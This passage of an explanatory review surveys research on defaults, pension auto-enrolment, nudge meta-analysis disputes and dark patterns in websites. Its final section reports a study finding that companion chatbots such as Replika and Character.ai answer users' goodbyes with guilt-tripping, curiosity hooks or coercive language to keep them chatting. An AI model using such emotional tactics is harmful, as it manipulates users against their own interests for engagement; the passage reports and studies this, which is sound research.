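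Effects varied widely around the average. White and colleagues report that they ranged from about −0.5 to 2, and that the features the meta-analysts examined accounted for only 6.7% of the variance. Some defaults backfired. In one study of parents deciding whether to vaccinate their sons against human papillomavirus, 75% chose vaccination when the default was not to vaccinate, compared with 52% when vaccination was the default. Another study found that defaults also backfired among shoppers who were sceptical of the seller, which makes sense if people read a default as advice and distrust the adviser.

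### Replications and time pressure

Chandrashekar, Adelina and colleagues (2023), in *Defaults versus framing*, repeated two classic default experiments with 1,920 participants in total. They replicated Johnson and Goldstein's organ-donation result in a larger sample, and it made no difference whether participants could change their decision later. The other experiment, about consenting to receive health information, showed no default effect. Participants responded instead to whether the wording was positive or negative. When the researchers applied that experiment's design to organ donation, the default effect also did not appear. A default that works in one organ-donation scenario may therefore not work in another with different wording.

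White and colleagues argue that decision time explains part of this inconsistency. In their first experiment, 122 online workers earned a ten-cent bonus and could give it to a children's cancer charity. Half of them would donate unless they clicked on a smiley face, and the other half would donate only if they clicked on it. The default affected people who decided quickly. In further experiments the researchers controlled how long participants had to decide, sometimes allowing only two seconds. Across all the experiments, defaults clearly affected hurried decisions, even when participants did not know that their time was limited, and had little or no effect on slower ones.

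Some participants may not have managed to switch within two seconds, in which case the default determined their choice without influencing their judgement. Two earlier studies, of light bulbs and hotel amenities, found that time made no difference, though their quickest participants took around 20 seconds or more. Pensions are harder for the theory to explain, because new employees have weeks to decide and still tend to keep the default. These findings could be reconciled if the time people spend thinking matters more than the time they have, since an employee with a month to choose a pension may not think about it at all.

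### Consent is not a transplant

The organ-donation experiments measure what people say they would agree to. Switching to an opt-out law can quickly increase the number of people the state counts as willing donors, because anyone who does nothing counts as a yes. Neither the experiments nor the state's count measures the number of transplants. A transplant also requires that the donor die in circumstances that leave the organs usable, that the hospital recognise this in time, that a suitable recipient be available and, in many countries, that the family agree. A default on a form affects none of the medical steps. It may even make the family's decision harder, because a person who never opted out may have approved of donation or may never have thought about it.

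White and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Parsons in which introducing a donation default did not increase donation. One study is not conclusive, and countries that change the default often change hospital practice and publicity at the same time, so the default's own effect is hard to isolate. Even so, the experimental gap between 42% and 82% cannot be used to predict how many lives a default would save.

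### Retirement saving over a working life

Automatic enrolment in pensions is the most important use of defaults in public policy, and economists have traced its effects much further than those of organ donation defaults. In an early American study by Madrian and Shea, 86% of new employees joined the company's retirement plan when enrolment was the default, compared with 50% when they had to sign up. Automatic escalation, which raises contributions every year unless the employee objects, looked just as promising. According to one estimate, about 25% of employees accepted it when they had to ask for it, compared with about 85% when it was the default.

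Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller than We Thought?*, measured how much these policies add to long-run savings. They studied nine American firms that introduced one or both policies between 2005 and 2011, and compared 62,430 employees hired in the year after the change with 55,937 hired in the year before. All the firms offered a 401(k), a workplace account to which employees contribute part of their salary and employers usually add a matching contribution.

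An extrapolation from the first year that assumes 85% of employees accept escalation gives an average gain of 2.6% of income across the nine firms, but the researchers' full calculation gives 0.6%. Automatic enrolment alone raised saving by 0.6% of income, escalation added 0.2% where enrolment was already automatic, and introducing both together raised saving by 0.8%. *Nudges and Retirement Saving* (2024), a summary of an earlier draft from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, put the effect of escalation at 0.3%.

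A hypothetical employee earns $3,000 a month. Her firm automatically enrols her in a savings plan at 3% of salary, or $90 a month, and adds $45 a month. When she leaves after ten months, the account holds $1,350.

1. **Catching up.** Without automatic enrolment she would have signed up by herself after six months and saved $540 by the time she left. The default has therefore added $810, not $1,350.
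2. **Changing jobs.** The firm's contributions become hers only after three years, so she forfeits all $450 of them. Had she signed up by herself, she would have forfeited $180. The default's contribution is now the difference between $900 and $360 of her own money, or $540.
3. **Withdrawing.** Her account holds less than $1,000, so under the rules of the time the firm can close it and send her a cheque. If she spends the money, the default has added nothing to her retirement savings.

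Her case is extreme, but each part of it is common. In a large set of plans run by the investment company Vanguard, 29% of new employees left within a year and 52% within three. At the firms that Choi and colleagues studied, departing employees cashed out 42% of their balances. Automatic enrolment leaves more people with small accounts, which are the most likely to be cashed out. The share of savings lost in this way was therefore nine percentage points higher among employees who had joined under the automatic policies. Others can also catch up with automatically enrolled employees who stay. Research on 46 other plans found that automatic enrolment stopped adding to employees' total contributions after their first year, because colleagues who had enrolled by themselves chose higher rates.

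Opting out mainly weakens automatic escalation. In 21 plans with automatic escalation, only 43% of employees accepted the first increase in their contribution rate, 36% the second and 29% the third. Many of the increases that took place would have happened without it. Employees who change jobs also start again at the lowest rate.

The nine firms are a small sample, and the employees who joined before and after each change may have differed in ways the researchers could not observe. Employees accept escalation more often in Vanguard's plans, at rates of 60% to 63%. When Choi and colleagues used those rates and assumed that nobody would have raised their contributions anyway, the estimated effect rose to 0.9% of income for escalation and 1.1% for both policies together. Even these generous figures are well below the early hopes. A gain of 0.6% is still $300 a year on a salary of $50,000, and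 money that workers withdraw between jobs may help them through a difficult month. But the policies add much less to retirement savings than their effect on enrolment suggests.

### The dispute over the average nudge

Besides defaults, nudges include reminders, simpler forms, comparisons with what neighbours do, and changes in the order or position of options. In 2022 Mertens and colleagues combined 447 effects of nudges from 212 publications and reported an average of d = 0.43. That July, the journal that published their paper also published three replies. All three concluded that publication bias had greatly inflated the average, and two used several methods to correct for the bias.

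A selection model estimates how much likelier journals are to publish significant results than others. It looks for a break in the results near the threshold of significance, where a study's t statistic, its effect divided by its standard error, reaches 1.96. Without selection there should be about as many studies just below that line as just above it. Suppose a literature contains 90 significant studies with an average effect of 0.5 and 30 non-significant ones with an average of 0.1. The simple average is 0.40. If the model estimates that non-significant studies are only a tenth as likely to appear, each of the 30 stands for ten, and the corrected average is

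(90 × 0.5 + 300 × 0.1) ÷ 390 = 0.19.

Another family of methods uses the fact that small studies need large effects to reach significance. It fits a line through the results,

observed effect = a + b × standard error,

and takes *a*, the effect expected in an infinitely large study, as the corrected average. If studies with standard errors of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 report average effects of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, then *a* is zero. In the nudge data the slope *b* is 2.10, close to the 1.96 standard errors that a result needs to be significant. The danger is that small studies may have larger effects for honest reasons. Researchers who speak to every participant in person, for example, usually run smaller experiments than those who send a million letters.

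*No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions* (Szaszi, Higney and colleagues, 2022) applied a selection model and two simpler corrections. One uses only studies large enough to detect the effect reliably, and the other, called trim and fill, adds imaginary studies until the results are symmetrical around their average. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) averaged across many models, including selection models and fitted lines, giving more weight to those that predicted the data better. The last column of the table translates each average into sales of the newspaper's annual plan, which 40% of visitors buy without a nudge.

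| Analysis of the same data | Average d | Annual-plan sales |
|---|---|---|
| Mertens and colleagues, no correction | 0.43 | 59% |
| Mertens and colleagues, assuming moderate bias | 0.31 | 54% |
| Mertens and colleagues, assuming severe bias | 0.08 | 44% |
| Szaszi and colleagues, selection model | −0.01 | 40% |
| Szaszi and colleagues, large studies only | 0.07 | 43% |
| Szaszi and colleagues, trim and fill | 0.08 | 44% |
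| Maier and colleagues, all estimates | 0.04 | 42% |
| Maier and colleagues, most precise estimate per study | 0.11 | 45% |

The title of the reply by Maier and colleagues is stronger than its results. Their analysis compares how well the data fit an average effect of exactly zero and a nonzero one. For all nudges together, the two fitted about equally well, so the result was inconclusive. When the analysis used only the most precise estimate from each study, the data favoured a nonzero average by about 3 to 1. The evidence for a zero average was strong only for nudges that provide information (about 34 to 1) and those that offer assistance, such as reminders (about 9 to 1). For changes in the structure of a choice, which include defaults, the result was again inconclusive.

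Even if the average effect is near zero, individual nudges can have large effects. Szaszi and colleagues point out that, assuming severe bias, 95% of true effects would lie within 1.00 of the average of 0.08, so some nudges could backfire badly and others could work very well. They name defaults as one of the few kinds of nudge that can reasonably be expected to have large effects. The third reply, Bakdash and Marusich's *Left-truncated effects and overestimated meta-analytic means* (2022), showed that the results in most areas stop abruptly near zero and have a long tail of very large positive effects. About 63% of the effects were smaller than the reported average of 0.43, so that average overstated the typical effect even before any correction.

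### What happened when governments tried it

In *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2020) used records from two American nudge units, teams that apply behavioural science to public services. The units had kept the results of every trial, including the failures, so there was no need to guess about missing studies. The main analysis covers 126 trials with more than 23 million people, most of whom received a redesigned letter, email or postcard.

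The nudges raised the share of people who did what the government wanted by an average of 1.4 percentage points, from 17.2%. In a comparison group of 26 papers from academic journals, the average increase was 8.7 points, from 26.0%. On the scale used by Mertens and colleagues, these averages are roughly d = 0.05 and d = 0.23. The nudge units' average is therefore close to the corrected averages in the table, though DellaVigna and Linos, unlike Mertens and colleagues, excluded defaults.

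Publication bias explains much of the gap. The typical journal experiment had 484 people in each treatment group and could reliably detect only effects of 6.3 points or more. The typical government trial had about 10,000 per group and could detect an effect of 0.8 points. More than four times as many journal papers had a best result just above the significance threshold as just below it. DellaVigna and Linos estimated that a study without a significant result had about a one-in-ten chance of being published, and correcting for this reduced the journal average to 3.2 points. In their 2020 draft, they concluded that selective publication could account for the whole difference. Choi and colleagues report that the published version lowers this to 60–70%.

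The nudges also differed. Academics more often dealt with people face to face or changed how a choice was designed, while the government teams had to work within the limits of official correspondence. The 1.4-point figure is therefore a good estimate of what a better letter achieves, but not of what a government could achieve by changing a default. A letter with that effect sent to a million people would lead 14,000 more to act, at almost no extra cost.

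### Whether the average means anything

The psychologists Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, who write the blog Data Colada, reject both the original average and its corrections. For *Meaningless Means #1* (2022), they looked up the studies with the largest and smallest effects in two categories of the Mertens data. The largest effect on food choices, d = 3.08, came from a cafeteria that served some customers 50% more pasta, and those customers ate more. The smallest, −0.24, came from an online experiment in which a menu listed vegetarian dishes in a separate section. The average of the two is 1.42, which doesn't describe the effect of either larger portions or separate menu sections. The minus sign is also arbitrary, because the menu researchers had expected a separate section to reduce orders of those dishes, and the result confirmed this.

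Some of the studies were also poor tests. The largest effect of reminders came from text messages about bedtime sent to teenagers. The messages did not significantly change sleep in the full sample of 46, but the meta-analysis included only the 20 white students, whose sleep did change significantly. *Meaningless Means #2*, published later in 2022 by the same three authors, examined the journal papers that DellaVigna and Linos had used. The three largest effects came from a paper on a Swedish supermarket where an actor dressed as an employee encouraged shoppers to buy organic bananas. The control condition was the previous week's sales, so shoppers were not randomly assigned to it. Without that paper, the journal average falls from 8.7 to 6.4 points. DellaVigna and Linos accepted the lower figure and noted that it is still far above 1.4.

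Correcting for publication bias cannot fix such a mixture. For financial decisions, Maier and colleagues estimated an average effect of zero with no variation between studies. Taken literally, this would mean that no nudge affects any financial choice, not even the default on a car insurance form. Simmons and colleagues find that implausible. They add that publication bias can also cause effects to be underestimated, since researchers may not bother to test nudges whose large effects are obvious.

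Maier replied that an average can still be meaningful when effects vary widely. The average would be useful to someone choosing a nudge at random from the literature, or to a government deciding whether to fund a nudge unit. But a hospital choosing between a reminder and a new default would do better to look at studies of reminders and defaults in hospitals.

### New analyses in 2026

Four years later, researchers were still calculating new averages from the same data, and recent work has clarified which assumptions drive them. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?*, a blog post from September 2026, notes that 91% of the effects in the Mertens data are positive. Most selection models assume that true effects follow a symmetrical bell curve. If the curve is centred near zero, almost half of all nudges must backfire, and the models assume that those results went unpublished. The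 same data would arise if most nudges had tiny positive effects, a few had large ones and hardly any backfired. The published results alone are not enough to tell which account is true.

The post then uses a method that does not assume a bell curve and estimates an average effect of d = 0.37 for positive results, with a 95% interval from 0.14 to 0.60. It also estimates that about 72% of the significant positive results would be significant again if researchers repeated the studies exactly. *Adaptive procedures for boundary FDR control* (2026), a statistics paper, offers similar evidence. It re-examined 261 significant nudge experiments, allowing for selection, and found a higher share of extremely small p-values, which chance rarely produces, than in research on "growth mindset", the belief that ability can improve.

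These results are good evidence that many published nudges worked where researchers tested them. But 0.37 is less useful for planning because it leaves out the failures, and an official choosing a nudge does not know in advance whether it will fail. Even if true effects were centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.3, the positive ones would average 0.24.

Another post on the same blog, *Closer to Zero Does Not Mean Closer to the Truth*, explains how the method of Maier and colleagues can shrink a real effect twice. Its models assume that small effects are more likely than large ones, which may reduce the estimate of a true average effect of 0.20 to 0.10 when the data are weak. The method then averages this estimate with that of models in which the effect is exactly zero. If both kinds of model get equal weight, the final estimate is 0.05.

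Cai, Pernoud and Xu (2026), in *Does p-Hacking Mitigate or Exacerbate the Effects of Publication Bias?*, add p-hacking to the model. P-hacking means adjusting an analysis until the result becomes significant, for example by dropping a few outliers. When journals reject nearly everything that is not significant, p-hacking can lower the average published effect rather than inflate it further, because the studies published without it mostly have very large estimates, and small adjustments let more modest results join them. Cai and colleagues estimate that selection alone would have produced a published average of 0.96 among the most significant results of each study, whereas the actual average was 0.53. They estimate the true average at 0.17, with a 95% interval from about −0.08 to 0.43, which contains zero, nearly all the earlier corrections and, at its very edge, the original figure.

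In a separate set of studies, the result depended heavily on the choice of correction. *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change* (Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 144 estimates of attempts to make households greener without paying them. The average improvement was d = 0.09 before correction. After correction it was zero, and the data favoured zero over a real effect by about 63 to 1, but nearly all the weight in that calculation went to one fitted-line model. With selection models only, the average was 0.06 and the test was inconclusive. Information had almost no effect under either method. For the 11 estimates classed as nudges, the corrected average was 0.17 and the data slightly favoured a real effect.

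Large replications can be used to check the corrections. *Forecasting Replication Study Results from Meta-Analyses* (2026) describes a comparison by Kvarven and colleagues of 15 psychology topics that each had both a meta-analysis and a replication run by many laboratories. The meta-analyses gave inflated effects, and three standard corrections did not bring them meaningfully closer to the replication results. A corrected average therefore deserves less trust than its narrow interval suggests, whether or not it is close to zero.

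This leaves the complete records of the nudge units as the best guide to ordinary nudges. Kaiser, Kloidt and colleagues found consistent results when they pooled 269 meta-analyses of nudges, incentives and training in decision-making (abstract in RePEc's *New Economics Papers on Nudge and Boosting*, 2025). The average effect was 0.17 before correction and 0.06 afterwards, and the corrected effects varied so much that about a third of them could be negative.

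### Which nudges hold up, and for how long

Among nudges, defaults have the strongest evidence of large effects on a choice at the moment people make it. They work best when people have no firm preference, give the matter little thought and trust whoever set the default. Their effect can last for years if the situation stays the same. In Britain, the minimum pension contribution under automatic enrolment rose from 2% to 5% and then to 8% of income without a significant increase in opting out, although employees who left also gave up a growing contribution from their employer. American evidence shows that changing jobs can undo the effect of the same kind of default within months.

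Reminders have small effects, but large trials have confirmed some of them. *Megastudy shows that reminders boost vaccination but adding free rides does not* reports a COVID-19 trial in which messages to people who had already had a vaccination raised the share who got a booster within 30 days by 1.05 percentage points, from about 5%. The messages also raised flu vaccinations by 0.34 points. Offering a free ride to the vaccination site added nothing, although both experts and lay people had expected it to help. Reminders can help people who meant to get a vaccine and forgot, though they can do little for people who object to it.

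How long an effect needs to last depends on the behaviour. A vaccination is complete after one visit, so a reminder only needs to work for a single day. Exercise has to continue, and few of the programmes in the gym megastudy had a lasting effect. Larger portions make people eat more at that meal, but there is no reason to expect an effect at the next one, and the scientist who ran the pasta study does not consider larger portions a nudge.

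Information alone has worked least well in both the general nudge data and the climate studies. A label or leaflet helps only people who did not already know the fact, care about it and can act on it at that moment, whereas a default also works on people who never read the page.

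## Dark patterns in websites, apps and chatbots

The inertia that keeps employees in a pension plan also keeps people paying for streaming services they have stopped watching. Companies can exploit this inertia as easily as governments can. They also know more about it than outside researchers do, because they can test different pages on their own customers and keep the results secret. In *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, Luguri and Strahilevitz (2019) suspect that dark patterns have spread because these tests showed they were profitable. They cite a survey by Mathur and colleagues that found dark patterns on over 11% of more than 11,000 shopping sites, most often on the most popular ones. The true share is probably higher, since the survey left out several common kinds.

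### Effort, knowledge, attention and emotion

Most dark patterns act on one of four things: how much effort a choice takes, what the user knows, what the user notices, or how the user feels. Designs that act on effort often use obstruction, putting extra steps in front of an option so that fewer people choose it. Designs that act on knowledge hide a fact, reveal it late, or ask a question that is easy to misread.

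| Acts on | What the user sees | What the user does | What the user ends up with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort | A button for joining, but only a phone number for cancelling | Puts off the call | Another month's bill |
| Effort | A cookie banner with "accept all" and "settings" but no "reject all" | Accepts, or closes the banner | Tracking she would have refused |
| Knowledge | A ticket price that leaves out a compulsory fee | Picks a seat, then pays the fee at the checkout | A dearer seat than she would have picked |
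| Knowledge | "Do you want to cancel?", with the buttons "Cancel" and "Continue" | Presses the wrong button | A subscription she meant to end |
| Attention | A bright "accept" button above a grey "reject" button | Clicks the bright one | A choice she barely considered |
| Emotion | A countdown, or a refusal button that reads "No thanks, I don't care about the truth" | Hurries, or feels guilty and gives in | A purchase she had not planned |

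A single page can act on several of these at once. Luguri and Strahilevitz describe an "unsubscribe" link in the retailer Best Buy's 2019 marketing emails. The link led to a page with three options, and the option to keep receiving every email was already ticked. A customer who clicked "unsubscribe" and then "submit" therefore stayed on the list. The ticked option relied on inertia, and the word "unsubscribe" misled customers about what they had done.

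### A subscription that did not exist

The best-known test of these designs, Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021), used an invented product in two online experiments on American adults. The first had just under 2,000 participants and the second just under 4,000. In the first experiment, participants answered questions about privacy, and the researchers then told them that they had been enrolled in an identity theft protection plan. The plan would be free for six months and then cost either $8.99 or $38.99 a month, with the price assigned at random.

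The control group could accept or decline with one click. In the mild condition, the first screen offered a recommended "accept" button and a button for "other options". People who chose "other options" had to click a statement that they did not want to protect their data or credit history, and then give a reason. The aggressive condition added several screens of information about identity theft, each displayed for at least ten seconds. It ended with a confusingly worded question about whether the person really wanted to decline.

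| Condition | Accepted the plan | Persuasion rate | Share of acceptances due to the design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 11.3% | – | – |
| Mild | 25.8% | 16% | 56% |
| Aggressive | 41.9% | 34% | 73% |

The last column is the increase in the acceptance rate over the control group, divided by the acceptance rate with the design. It exceeds half whenever a design more than doubles acceptance. Luguri and Strahilevitz proposed in their draft that the law automatically prohibit such designs.

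The aggressive version made many people angry, but the mild one did not. A company that wants to keep its customers would therefore probably prefer the mild version, even though it produces fewer sign-ups. Less educated participants were more susceptible, especially to the mild version.

When the researchers used dark patterns, people accepted the plan about as often at $38.99 a month as at $8.99, with no detectable difference. Price did not matter in the second experiment either. But the researchers never charged anyone, and even participants who believed the story had six free months in which to cancel. The experiments are therefore better evidence of which designs work than of how many people would keep paying $38.99 a month.

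In the second experiment, the researchers tested individual designs. Hidden information, trick questions and obstruction worked best. Loaded language and claims that the plan was popular had moderate effects, while messages urging people to act at once did not increase sign-ups. The newspaper's countdown clock may therefore earn it less than the pre-ticked box. *Dark patterns in online shopping* found that every dark pattern it tested made people more inclined to buy on impulse, but the shopping in that experiment was hypothetical too.

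### What people click on cookie banners

Cookie banners, which ask visitors for permission to track them, let researchers study real choices, though each choice matters much less than one about a subscription. In *Designing Consent* (Farronato, Fradkin and Lin, 2025), 563 Americans installed a browser extension that replaced websites' own banners with one of six designs, chosen at random for each new site. The extension passed each choice on to the website wherever it could. Participants first visited 20 sites the researchers had picked, then browsed as usual for a week.

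The neutral banner displayed all the options with equal prominence, but people still accepted all cookies on 65% of visits to the assigned sites and 61% of visits in ordinary browsing. The table shows how the other designs changed choices in ordinary browsing, in percentage points.

| Banner | Accept all | Reject all | Close without choosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 61% | 14% | 22% |
| "Reject all" hidden behind "settings" | +5.4 | −9.4 | +1.9 |
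| "Accept all" hidden behind "settings" | −42.7 | +8.6 | +30.2 |
| "Accept all" on top | +3.8 | −0.1 | −4.1 |
| "Accept all" on top, other options grey | +3.1 | −1.6 | −2.0 |
| "Reject all" on top | +0.4 | +2.0 | −2.3 |

Hiding the reject button had by far the largest effect of the designs that companies use. On the assigned sites, it lowered the rejection rate by 17.8 percentage points, from 24% to about 6%, so nearly three quarters of the rejections disappeared. The figure appears as "17.8%" in the paper's introduction, but the detailed results show that it means percentage points. Acceptance rose by only 8.3 points, and the rest of the people who would have rejected cookies closed the banner or went into the settings and allowed some kinds of cookie.

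Moving "accept all" to the top raised acceptance by a few percentage points, mostly among people who would otherwise have closed the banner. Making the other buttons grey had no measurable effect. The designs worked no better for popular websites than for obscure ones, although people accept cookies more readily from sites they know.

Closing the cookie banner was the second most common response in ordinary browsing. In the survey at the end of the study, 52.2% of participants thought that clicking the X meant rejecting cookies, and 21.7% thought it meant accepting them. Most American websites treat it as acceptance. A website can therefore collect data from people who believe they have refused, even if its banner has no hidden buttons or misleading wording.

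### The cost of being asked

Farronato and colleagues also estimated how much different consent systems are worth to users. They used the experiment to infer how much people like or dislike each cookie option and how strongly an extra click deters them. An extra click takes about four seconds, so they used people's incomes to put a dollar value on it, then converted their other estimates to dollars.

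Their model divides users into three types: 45% who like to accept, 37% who decide site by site, and 18% who strongly dislike tracking. The table gives the estimated value per person per week. The zero point is arbitrary, so only the differences between rows are meaningful.

| System | Average user | Users who dislike tracking |
|---|---|---|
| Usual American banner: reject button hidden, closing means accepting | $2.03 | −$2.63 |
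| Usual European banner: nothing hidden, closing means rejecting | $2.58 | $0.91 |
| Nothing hidden, closing means accepting | $2.65 | −$0.12 |
| The same, if everyone knows what closing means | $2.89 | $0.60 |
| One choice in the browser for all sites | $6.63 | $5.03 |

For the average user, replacing the American banner with the European one is worth 55 cents a week. The whole gain comes from users who dislike tracking, who are each $3.54 better off. Those who like to accept lose 3 cents, and those who decide site by site lose 15 cents. When most people would have chosen what the company wanted anyway, the average effect of a dark pattern can understate the harm it does to the rest.

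A single choice in the browser brings a much larger gain because it saves time. People spent 7.34 seconds on a neutral banner in ordinary browsing and visited about 53 sites a week. If every site had a banner, they would spend about six and a half minutes a week on banners, worth about $4 at the average American wage. In the model, even forcing everybody to accept all cookies, or to reject them all, is better for the average user than any system of separate banners. Among participants, 62.4% preferred a browser-wide tool and 13.4% preferred to choose on each site.

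These dollar figures are much less certain than the effects on clicks. They assume that a few seconds of browsing are worth as much as the same time spent on paid work, that nobody designs the browser's own question to steer the answer, and that one person's data does not affect anyone else. The description of the model also swaps the shares of people who held each belief about the X (52% and 22%). If the calculation contains the same error, the estimates that depend on people's beliefs are wrong, but the estimate of the time saved by a browser-wide choice would not change.

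### Subscriptions that people forget

In the cookie study, users who made an unwanted choice usually lost some privacy. With unwanted subscriptions they lose money, but a bank statement does not show whether a customer still wants the service. Einav, Klopack and Mahoney (2025), in *Selling Subscriptions*, estimated this from what happens when a payment card expires or goes missing.

A subscription renews automatically as long as the customer's card works. When the bank issues a new card, the customer usually has to enter its details, and a customer who does nothing stops paying. The default has switched from staying to leaving, although the service and its price are the same. A rise in cancellations would therefore mean that some customers had been paying for a service they no longer wanted or would not take a minute to keep.

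Researchers followed 635,021 subscriptions to ten large American services, including entertainment, security and newspapers. About 2% of the original subscribers left in an ordinary month, but about 8% left in each of the two months around the replacement of their payment card. Spending on groceries and petrol returned fully to its old level on the new card, which suggests that most people had not switched to another card and moved their subscriptions there.

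The researchers then built a model in which the value of a service to each customer drifts up and down over time. Customers who are paying attention cancel once the value falls below the price, but in any given month they pay attention only with probability λ. When a card is replaced, λ rises to 1. If a service never becomes worth its price again, the average number of unwanted payments is

(1 − λ) ÷ λ.

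Across the ten services, λ averaged 0.18. At that value, somebody who has lost interest in the newspaper and pays £8 a month would make about four and a half unwanted payments, or £36 in total. For the service whose customers were least attentive, λ was 0.045, which would mean 21 unwanted payments.

Sellers earned an average of 87% more from existing subscribers than they would have if those customers had been fully attentive. The increase ranged from 14% to 230% depending on the service. A second model assumes that customers pay attention but find it a nuisance to cancel or to re-enter their card details, and it gives an average increase of 120%. Einav and colleagues cannot tell from the data which model is right, but they think inattention matters more.

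Only some of that extra revenue is harm. Of the accounts that stopped paying for two months or more, about a fifth came back, so some people had lost a service they wanted. The revenue calculation assumes that nobody returns, and it leaves out people who avoid subscriptions because they know they will forget to cancel. In a European newspaper experiment that Einav and colleagues cite, fewer people signed up when the subscription renewed automatically. Neither model assumes that a seller deceived anyone or made cancelling hard. A plain monthly renewal is enough to produce the effect, and the study does not measure how much larger it gets when sellers obstruct cancellation.

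### Fees at the checkout

StubHub, an event ticket resale website, ran one of the largest public experiments on revealing fees late. Since January 2014, it had shown buyers the full price from the start. For less than two weeks in August 2015, it hid its fee of about 15% from half of its American visitors until they reached the checkout. In *Price Salience and Product Choice*, Blake, Moshary and colleagues (2020) analysed the results for several million visitors.

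Visitors who saw the fee late spent almost 21% more. They were 14.1% more likely to buy anything, and those who bought spent 5.4% more on average, partly because they chose seats nearer the stage. A percentage fee adds more to expensive tickets than to cheap ones, so leaving it out makes the best seats look like better value than they are.

Suppose a fan is willing to spend $100 in total. She picks a $100 ticket if the site shows full prices, but if it leaves out the fee, she picks a ticket marked $100 that costs $115 at the checkout. She could go back and look for one marked $87, but she has already found a seat she likes and would have to start searching again. Many people did go back, and many gave up. Of the visitors who reached the final page, 18.5% bought a ticket if they had only just learned of the fee, compared with 33.4% if they had known the full price all along. StubHub still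 sold more tickets when it left out the fee at first, because the lower displayed prices brought many more people to the final page.

Experience with the site gave buyers only a little protection. Among people who had visited at least ten times before, showing the fee late still raised spending by 15%. Buyers didn't seem to punish the site either, since those who had seen the fee late were slightly more likely to return within a year. After the experiment, StubHub showed the fee late to everyone.

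An earlier StubHub experiment, in 2012, randomised football matches instead of visitors and gave a similar result, but was less precise because it covered only 99 matches. By contrast, a German cinema chain's sales did not change when it hid the surcharge for 3D films until the checkout. More of its 34,000 customers began a purchase, but more also dropped out at the end. Someone who wants to see a particular film has little to compare, whereas a StubHub buyer chooses among many seats at many prices. Fees revealed late may therefore do the most harm where options are hardest to compare.

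Some of the extra spending bought better seats, so it is not all lost. To measure the loss, a researcher would need to know how much those seats were worth to the buyers, which the sales data do not show.

### Manipulation or indifference

When a design moves ten people in a hundred from one option to another, those ten have not necessarily made a mistake. Some may not have cared which option they got, and others may have cared too little to click again. The case for calling the design manipulative is strongest for people who misunderstood the choice, or who wanted one thing and ended up with another.

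Raising the price is one way to tell these groups apart, because a person who is indifferent to a plan at $8.99 a month should not be indifferent to it at $38.99. Luguri and Strahilevitz found that dark patterns worked equally well at both prices, which suggests that people were not weighing up the offer, unless they never expected to be billed.

The cookie study gives more support to the idea that people were indifferent. Hiding a button cut its use by roughly 70%, whether the button accepted or rejected cookies. Rejecting would have taken the people who gave up only about four more seconds, so many of them probably did not care much about cookies on that particular site. But some may not have realised that "settings" let them refuse, and those who closed the banner believing that this rejected cookies were mistaken.

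In *Testing for Manipulation*, Bogliacino, Pejsachowicz and colleagues designed a more direct test. They asked 7,430 people in six European countries how large a monthly discount they would need before letting an entertainment service share their data with other companies. Each person then chose between a package that protected their data and a cheaper one that did not. The researchers set the discount €2.50 below the amount the person had asked for, so anyone who took the cheaper package contradicted their earlier answer. Participants earned about €5 for a consistent choice and €0.50 for an inconsistent one.

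Among people who had time to think, 37.8% chose inconsistently even without a dark pattern. Hiding the information about data behind three dots that people had to click raised that share by 12.3 percentage points. A message telling people not to waste time looking for something to watch raised it by 6.0 points. The same message with a picture matched to the person's gender and extraversion raised it by 9.8 points, but the difference between the two versions could easily be due to chance. When people lost money for every second they took, about 45% chose inconsistently without any dark pattern, and the patterns added only 4 to 6 points.

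These increases are better evidence of manipulation than a rise in sales would be, because they measure how often people act against a preference they have already stated. But more than a third of people contradicted themselves even on a page with no tricks, perhaps because one package showed a yearly price and the other a quarterly one, or because their first answer was a rough guess. One person's inconsistent choice therefore can't show that the page manipulated them, so the evidence has to come from the difference between randomly assigned groups.

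The researchers also tested a remedy in which some participants, after choosing, saw a summary of their package and had to confirm or change their choice. Among those who had time to think, this reduced inconsistent choices by between 0.3 and 2.5 points depending on the dark pattern, and none of the reductions was statistically significant. The summary may have given participants nothing new to consider. A modest benefit is still possible, since each estimate has a margin of error of more than 6 points either way.

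In a further experiment with lotteries, Bogliacino and colleagues found that an emotional message made people less consistent and slowed their learning over repeated rounds. Highlighting one of the lotteries did not have the same effect. Together with the cookie banner findings, this suggests that regulators and users should worry more about missing buttons than about the colour of buttons.

### When a chatbot answers a goodbye

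People talk to companion chatbots as friends or romantic partners, and the chatbots' makers earn more when users stay longer. Users can leave without telling the chatbot, but some say goodbye first, which gives it a chance to reply. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined these replies.

In three sets of chatbot conversations, between 11.5% and 23.2% contained a farewell from the user. The share exceeded half among some of the longest conversations, so the most engaged users are the most likely to say they are leaving.

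The researchers then tested six popular apps, including Replika, Character.ai and Chai. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o play the user, chat for four exchanges and say goodbye, then recorded the app's reply. Across 1,200 farewells, they report that 37% of replies used one of six emotional tactics. Some implied that the user should feel guilty for leaving so soon. Others hinted at something interesting, such as a selfie the user had not yet seen, or described the chatbot as physically holding the user back. If real users who said goodbye got such replies at the same rate, the tactics would appear in roughly 4% to 9% of all conversations.

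In experiments with 3,300 American adults, these replies increased engagement after people said goodbye by up to 14 times. That figure is for the most effective tactic, and the baseline is low because somebody who gets a polite farewell has little reason to write more. People stayed because they were curious about what the chatbot had hinted at or angry at being pressured, and enjoyment did not explain the effect. A person who writes back to complain counts as engaged even though the appeal did not persuade them.

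Curiosity hooks can keep people talking without their noticing why, while guilt and neediness are easy to spot. In the final experiment, the tactics made people more likely to feel manipulated, to say they would stop using the app and to speak badly of it. Needy or coercive language increased these reactions most. Participants stated their intentions after a short encounter, so their answers may not predict what a long-standing user would do. An attached user might be more forgiving or find it harder to leave. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) cites Replika users who felt guilt and shame about "abandoning" their companion when they deleted it or left it idle. It also reports that some companions make this worse by describing themselves as hurt or afraid.

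It is also unclear who, if anyone, designed these replies. A company may have instructed or trained its chatbot to delay departures, or a model that has learned from human conversation may produce "Leaving already?" on its own. The test recorded the replies but could not establish their cause. The cause matters on accounts that define manipulation by the manipulator's intention, even though the effect on the user is the same.

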